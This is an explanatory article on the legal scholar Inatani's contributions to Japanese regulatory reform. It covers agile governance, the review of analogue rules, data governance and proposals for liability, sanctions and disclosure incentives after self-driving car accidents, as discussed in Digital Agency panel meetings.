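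The lawyer Masakazu Masujima, who spoke next, largely agreed with this diagnosis. Masujima said that Japanese regulators mostly rely on the threat of action, and that companies overreact to that threat and to pressure from their peers. Masujima doubted that this would keep working as business became more global. For example, it works badly on a foreign company that doesn't care about its reputation in Japan.

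Several members questioned the details. One asked how a court could decide which companies belonged to a responsible group when everything was connected and new parts could join later. The first presenter, evidently Inatani, replied that some countries insure every accident of a certain kind, but agreed that incentives would need separate thought. Insurance allows the victim to be paid without first defining the group, but it doesn't settle who should improve the product, the question that matters most to Inatani.

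Another member pointed out that one individual is still clearly to blame in some cases, and asked for criteria for deciding which work suited agile methods. The presenter agreed that the group needed to settle this. The concession was significant because, without such criteria, a company could describe ordinary carelessness as a lesson for the whole system.

At an extra session two days later, a member said that companies dislike sharing reports of near misses, and that some cannot get them even from their own staff. Another member mentioned a Japanese law on misleading advertising, under which a company that voluntarily refunds its customers can receive a lighter sanction. This is probably the best precedent the members raised for Inatani's idea, because it already rewards companies for putting things right. But a hidden fault in an AI system is harder to find than a misleading advertisement,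 which regulators can usually see for themselves, and the fault may cause harm that a refund cannot repair.

One commenter wrote that Inatani's presentation was very stimulating and a foundation for the group's later work, but that theories of this kind tend to overlook the positive value of disputes. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it would not have volunteered, and it lets a victim challenge a settlement that suits everyone else. A system built on cooperation would need to preserve the opportunity to sue.

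### Reforming "analogue" rules

Some of the study group's ideas soon spread beyond METI. In November 2021 officials were drafting principles for a review of all existing regulation, and agile governance was one of the principles. Inatani joined the review's working group at the Digital Agency in February 2022 and stayed until September 2023.

The review mainly targeted what officials call analogue rules, which require a person to do something that technology might now do. METI's briefing slides on regulation for the digital age list four kinds: rules that require on-site visual checks, periodic inspections, somebody's constant presence, or dealings on paper or face to face. Cameras, sensors, AI and online services can often do the same job. For instance, officials can now use satellite images to check that farmers have planted the crops for which they claim subsidies.

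By April 2026, ministries had finished reviewing 8,038 provisions, or 98% of the total, according to the Digital Agency's *The Digital System Reform Review committee (10th Meeting)* (2026). Only about 34% of local governments had completed or were carrying out a review of their own rules at the end of March 2026, up from about 23% a year earlier. The agency wanted to raise that share above 50% by March 2027.

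A rule that an inspector must look inside a sewer pipe can become a rule that somebody must find the cracks, by eye or by camera. The new rule is closer to a performance standard, which states the result and leaves the method open, so it is less likely to become outdated. The review itself was fairly traditional, however. Officials in Tokyo listed the provisions, set deadlines and counted the results. Its success is good evidence that Japan can remove obsolete rules, but shows almost nothing about whether companies will report their own faults, the harder part of Inatani's proposal.

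Inatani became chair of the Digital System Reform Review Committee, the panel now overseeing this work, at its meeting on 22 April 2025. Inatani had joined as an ordinary member in October 2023, and the panel's founding notice lists Junji Annen, a lawyer and professor at Chuo University, as chair. Annen stepped down at the end of March 2025, according to the minutes of the April meeting. Kyoto University's profile gives October 2023 as the start of Inatani's time as chair, probably because it combines the date of joining with the later title.

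Inatani was still chairing the panel on 23 April 2026, the latest date on record for any of these government posts. (The agency's machine-translated minutes spell the name "Inadani".) Inatani mostly invited others to speak, then summed up at the end, saying the main problem was how to encourage undecided local governments. In a small-scale example of agile governance, Inatani advised the agency to begin a planned database of official notices with what it could manage, because trying to make it complete all at once would bring the work to a halt. Takafumi Ochiai, Inatani's partner on the digital human project, made the more ambitious suggestions about AI, saying that the actions of AI agents might not fit a uniform framework of responsibility.

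### Data governance

Since 2024 Inatani has also advised on data. The Digital Agency appointed Inatani to a study group on international data governance in January 2024 and to an advisory committee on the same subject that March. In April 2024 Inatani joined an expert community at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, on "data free flow with trust". This is a Japanese initiative to let data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. In December 2024 Inatani became chair of the Digital Agency's data security working group and a member of a Cabinet Secretariat panel on systems for using data.

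Inatani's Kyoto University profile still listed all five as current in November 2025. It also marked the automated-vehicle panel as "present", although that panel had finished its meetings in May 2024, so the label may only mean that nobody had entered an end date.

These appointments follow naturally from Inatani's earlier work, because an investigator who wants to learn from an AI accident needs the system's records, which may be in another country or contain personal information and trade secrets. The government was still working on the subject in July 2026, when it planned a certification scheme for projects that use public bodies' data, and guidelines on keeping the data safe that would take account of stakeholders' opinions (Cabinet Secretariat, *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要*, 2026).

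## What does Inatani propose when a self-driving car causes an accident?

Inatani's most detailed answer is in a written opinion for the first meeting of the automated-vehicle panel, which the Digital Agency convened in December 2023. The panel was a subgroup of the government's Mobility Working Group, according to Digital Agency slides from November 2024. The legal scholar Sōichirō Kozuka chaired it, and its members included engineers, a lawyer who represents crime victims, and people from the car and insurance industries. They mainly discussed level 4 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions without anyone ready to take over.

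Under current Japanese law, someone injured by a car usually claims compensation from its operator, the person or company that runs the car for their own benefit. The operator must pay unless it can prove several things, including that the car had no defect. Its insurer normally covers the cost and can then try to recover the money from the maker, but it must prove a defect to do so. Inatani worries that makers have too little reason to make cars safer if they pay only when someone else can prove a defect.

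### Why "negligence" and "defect" fit badly

Suppose a maker knows from testing that its software will misread a pedestrian about once every 100 million kilometres, but can't know where or when. Criminal negligence requires that the accused could have foreseen the accident in concrete terms. Inatani points out in the opinion that a court would always find the engineers guilty if it emphasised the known error rate, and never if it emphasised the particular mistake.

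Earlier cases don't settle the matter. The criminal law scholar Imai described two of them to the panel in March 2024, according to the Digital Agency's *AI 時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第 4 回) 議事録* (2024). In one, a patient lost a leg after someone connected an electric scalpel the wrong way round. The court acquitted the inexperienced doctor because the doctor could not have foreseen such a specific injury. In the other, the Supreme Court upheld a reckless driver's conviction for the death of someone on the back of the truck, although the driver had not known anyone was there.

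The term "defect" raises a similar problem. Officials told the panel that drivers' mistakes accounted for 1,971 of Japan's 2,550 fatal road accidents in 2022, so good software could prevent many deaths while still causing some. In a hypothetical region, human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year and software would cause 20, five of them in accidents that a careful human would have avoided. It is unclear whether that software is defective.

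In February 2024, Fujita, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, set out two ways to answer, according to the Digital Agency's *AI 時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第 3 回) 議事録* (2024). A court could judge each accident as if a human had been driving, and would find a defect in those five cases. But the operator would in effect be guaranteeing software that it cannot control. Alternatively, the court could ask whether the software was safe enough overall, and would find no defect. Five families would then have nobody to sue, although they could have sued a human driver.

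Inatani preferred the overall test because forcing an AI to behave like a person can make it perform worse. But he wanted generous compensation for the people the test left out. Fujita had suggested something like the state scheme for victims of hit-and-run drivers. Takahashi, the victims' lawyer, replied that this scheme pays at most ¥30 million, while damages are usually between ¥60 million and ¥100 million.

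### The written opinion

Inatani's proposals start with government performance standards for how safe a car must be. Specialist bodies would certify cars that met them, and regulators would revise the standards as the technology changed. Certification alone would not stop a dishonest maker from saving money on safety and undercutting an honest one, so Inatani again wants to reform liability and sanctions together with the rules.

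For civil liability, Inatani proposes no-fault compensation by the maker. An operator would also be liable if the way it ran the car substantially affected how the system behaved. The economic reasoning is that a maker that bears the full cost of its accidents will keep spending on safety as long as another million yen prevents more than a million yen of harm. It also has a reason to keep improving cars it has already sold.

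This reasoning applies only to risks that the maker can find. A self-driving car may one day exchange signals with traffic lights and other machines, and the combination may be dangerous in a way nobody expected. Inatani fears that if makers had to pay for such dangers too, they would spend too much looking for them and release useful cars too late. He therefore proposes exempting a maker that can prove a proper search did not reveal the risk. The maker would pay the victim first, and the state would reimburse it once a committee of experts accepted the proof.

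The exemption brings back part of the old problem. To decide whether a search was proper, the committee would have to answer much the same question as a court considering negligence, and most of the evidence would belong to the maker. The victim would still be better off, because they would be paid before anyone answered that question.

Permitted risk would protect individual engineers. If a car met the performance standard, society would already have accepted the remaining risk for the benefits, so the car's engineers should not face punishment for an accident. At present they could face up to five years in prison for causing death through professional negligence, an offence that a company cannot commit. Inatani thinks the company is usually the better target. In scandals over hidden recalls and false quality data, the cause is more often a company's culture than one malicious employee.

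Inatani therefore wants heavy sanctions for companies that sell cars below the standard, lie to certifiers or obstruct investigations. Whistleblowers would receive a share of the penalty and companies could obtain deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs), as in the United States. A company with a DPA would also have to make the car safer, and would lose its certification if it broke the agreement.

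Inatani proposes that a single agency for AI safety oversee all this. Several ministries currently share responsibility for self-driving cars, and he expects temporary committees to work slowly while an essential service stands idle. The agency would gain expertise through a "revolving door" with industry. This is surprising, because in 2020 he warned that regulators may come to serve the companies they regulate. He adds only that the arrangement should take an appropriate form.

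Inatani expected most of these reforms to take two or three years. Three were more urgent: wider use of performance standards, guidelines on permitted risk, and strict sanctions for companies that obstruct investigations.

### Getting companies to tell the truth

A collision involving a self-driving bus in the Paralympic athletes' village in August 2021 shows the difficulties investigators face. The engineer Suda, who chaired the investigation, described it to the panel in January 2024, according to the Digital Agency's *AI 時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第 2 回) 議事録* (2024). Neither the victim nor the guide who was directing traffic agreed to an interview, and the investigating committee had no power to compel them. Some of the automated-driving data had also disappeared.

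Inatani missed that meeting but sent a second opinion. In it, he proposes a national standard format for safety data, including data on near misses, with possible compensation for companies that have to share commercially valuable information. He also defends companies that put a price on safety. If 100,000 people would each pay ¥5,000 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would pay ¥500 million in total to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. A maker can use it to decide how much to spend on safety, and Inatani thinks it would be wrong to condemn the calculation itself.

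In his slides for the April 2024 meeting, Inatani explains why tougher liability alone may not produce more information. The more a company stands to lose from an accident, the more reason it has to hide the evidence. He calls this the "perverse effect", which he takes from a 1994 work by the American legal scholar Jennifer Arlen.

Some invented figures, which are not Inatani's, show how this works. Suppose a carmaker finds a fault that nobody else knows about. If it reports the fault, it pays L in liability and C in reporting costs, such as an internal investigation. If it hides the fault, it pays only if somebody discovers it, which has probability p, but it then pays L plus an extra penalty S for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper when

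p(L + S) > L + C.

Without an extra penalty, this can never be true, because p is at most 1. Suppose L is ¥10 billion and C is ¥1 billion. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the extra penalty must exceed ¥45 billion to make reporting worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, it must exceed only ¥12 billion. Rewards for whistleblowers help because they raise the chance of discovery.

Raising liability can have the perverse effect of giving a company more reason to hide a fault. If L doubles to ¥20 billion and the chance of discovery stays at 50%, the extra penalty must exceed ¥22 billion, so the ¥15 billion that used to be enough no longer is. The government cannot simply keep raising the penalty, because a small company cannot pay more than it has. Managers who expect to lose their jobs may also hide a fault that the company would do better to report.

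Inatani's solution is to make financial penalties and administrative action more severe at each of five steps:

1. The company finds a problem and reports it without hiding it.
2. It hides the problem for a short time, then reports it.
3. It hides the problem for a long time, then reports it.
4. It neglects the problem until others discover it, but then cooperates.
5. It neglects the problem until others discover it, and still refuses to cooperate.

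Companies also fear for their reputations. In a serious case, Inatani would have the company publicise its reforms and its independent monitor, so that customers have some reason to trust it again. Foreign companies are harder to reach. Inatani would rely on their wish to keep selling in Japan, in effect taking the market "hostage". He hopes the market is still attractive enough for this to work.

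The evidence for all this comes from the United States. Inatani argues that harsh penalties for companies achieved little there until prosecutors began using deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) seriously around 2003. But the second opinion also cites criticism that American companies still have too little reason to disclose safety faults and recall products. Toyota in 2014 and General Motors in 2015 both signed DPAs over safety faults after misleading customers or regulators. The agreements penalised the two companies, but the prospect of leniency had not led either to come forward promptly.

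Inatani's position on liability also shifted between December and April. In the first opinion, Inatani considers treating a failure to meet the performance standard as the "defect" or "negligence", but doubts that this would be enough, because even experts may not know whether a car meets the standard, and a maker may stop improving a car once it does. In March, Inatani still argued for considering stricter liability in the long run, because it would make companies compete on safety. The April slides take the performance-standard approach as their premise. They present it as a summary of the panel's discussion, so Inatani may have been building on what the others would accept.

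### Carmakers, prosecutors and bereaved families

Hatano, a Honda engineer who represented the carmakers' association, wanted a finite list of foreseeable accidents, clear tests for avoiding them, and a reason for any expansion of makers' liability. Inatani replied that a driver normally takes over managing a car's dangers when the maker delivers the car, but that with a driverless car the remaining dangers are in the software, which the maker still controls.

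In March the legal scholar Goto compared three systems of civil liability. The maker could be liable unless it proved the car had no defect. Makers could contribute to a public fund that would replace liability for cars that met the safety rules. Or Japan could keep the present system, in which the operator's insurer pays first. In 2018 the transport ministry had chosen to keep the present system because it pays victims quickly. About 75% of vehicles have voluntary insurance for injury to others, beyond the compulsory kind, and 99.6% of those voluntary policies have no upper limit.

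These figures weaken the case for no-fault compensation as a way to help victims, since most would receive full payment anyway, but they don't affect Inatani's argument about incentives. Inatani leaned towards holding the manufacturer liable, but thought that with good accident investigations this would differ little in practice from the present system.

The Justice Ministry objected to DPAs. Tamamoto, a ministry official, said that Japan's existing system of deals with suspects had produced only three cases since 2018, and that it excluded crimes against life because the public might not accept leniency. Lawmakers had also rejected deals over a suspect's own crime, partly because they feared suspects would deny everything at first in order to bargain. Prosecutors would have to investigate thoroughly before agreeing to a deal, so a deal would give a company little reason to help straight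 after an accident.

Inatani answered that a DPA was a demanding form of sanction and that the proposal had never included immunity for individuals. It could be an administrative measure against companies, based on whether the car was safe rather than on anyone's guilt. This answers much of the objection about public feeling, but it is a weaker answer to the practical objection, because an agency can only threaten a company convincingly if it could prove its case without the company's help. Yoshikai, another member, made a similar point, and added that a maker which had done everything properly would want to show investigators that it had. This is true of such a maker, but Inatani is mainly concerned with makers that have not done everything properly.

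Matsunaga, whose wife and daughter died in 2019 when an elderly driver pressed the wrong pedal, spoke for an association of bereaved families in April 2024. The Digital Agency's *AI 時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第 5 回) 議事録* (2024) records the association's strong support for self-driving cars, which Matsunaga called a "star of hope" for people in the countryside. But Matsunaga said the public would not accept a system in which engineers and manufacturers could never be punished for a car that broke traffic law. If the car obeyed the law and an accident still happened, the association saw no ground for criminal liability.

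This is close to permitted risk, except that the families' test is the existing traffic law rather than a new performance standard. The difference matters, for example, at a pedestrian crossing, which drivers must approach slowly enough to stop unless it is clear that nobody is about to cross. Takahashi suspected that software slowed down only when it detected someone, and had stood beside a crossing where one partly automated vehicle drove past without slowing. Inatani warned in March against simply making machines follow rules written for people, which could be like building a machine to stamp documents with a seal that nobody needs. But the crossing rule is obviously meant to protect a child the driver can't see, and a good performance standard would have to do that at least as well.

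Takahashi also suggested that victims should not have to prove a defect. Inatani agreed that this could help a lot, but expected companies to respond with only the evidence that suited them. Takahashi recalled that hospitals used to withhold medical records from patients who sued. Penalties and electronic records had since made this very difficult, and cars could have similar records. These records would show what the car did, but not necessarily what its engineers had known beforehand, so whistleblowers would still be useful.

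The administrative lawyer Harada instead proposed a compensation fund that owners, makers and road authorities would pay into. Investigators' findings would affect everyone's contributions the following year rather than who paid for a particular accident. Makers with better safety ratings would pay less. Harada admitted that such a large scheme was unlikely. The fund would give a maker less reason to hide the cause of any one crash than Inatani's no-fault compensation would, but also less reason to prevent that crash.

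### What the Digital Agency took up

The panel reported on 31 May 2024. That August the Digital Agency listed its goals in slides on the social rules for self-driving cars, which partly overlap with Inatani's proposals.

| Inatani's proposals | The Digital Agency's goals, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Performance standards with certification and regular revision | Specific, quantified safety standards or guidelines, with revisions to prevent repeat accidents |
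| No-fault compensation by the maker | None; compliance with reasonable standards would count in decisions on civil liability |
| Permitted risk for engineers whose cars meet the standard | Compliance would also count in decisions on criminal liability |
| Heavy sanctions for companies, rewards for whistleblowers, and DPAs | None |
| One agency for AI safety | An independent accident investigation body with legal powers, like the Japan Transport Safety Board |
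| Shared safety data | A system for sharing information for analysis |

The similarities are weak evidence of Inatani's influence. Takafumi Ochiai had also asked for quantified standards, and Suda had asked for an investigation body like the Transport Safety Board. The slides credit none of the three, and they leave out Inatani's most distinctive proposals, no-fault compensation and deferred prosecution agreements.

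Their absence matters because the agency kept the idea that complying with a standard could reduce a maker's liability, which would give the maker more to gain from appearing to comply. An investigation body with legal powers would make deception riskier, and Inatani had told the panel that such a body would be a great advance. But it would still have to find the evidence itself, because the agency's goals include no reward for companies that volunteer it.
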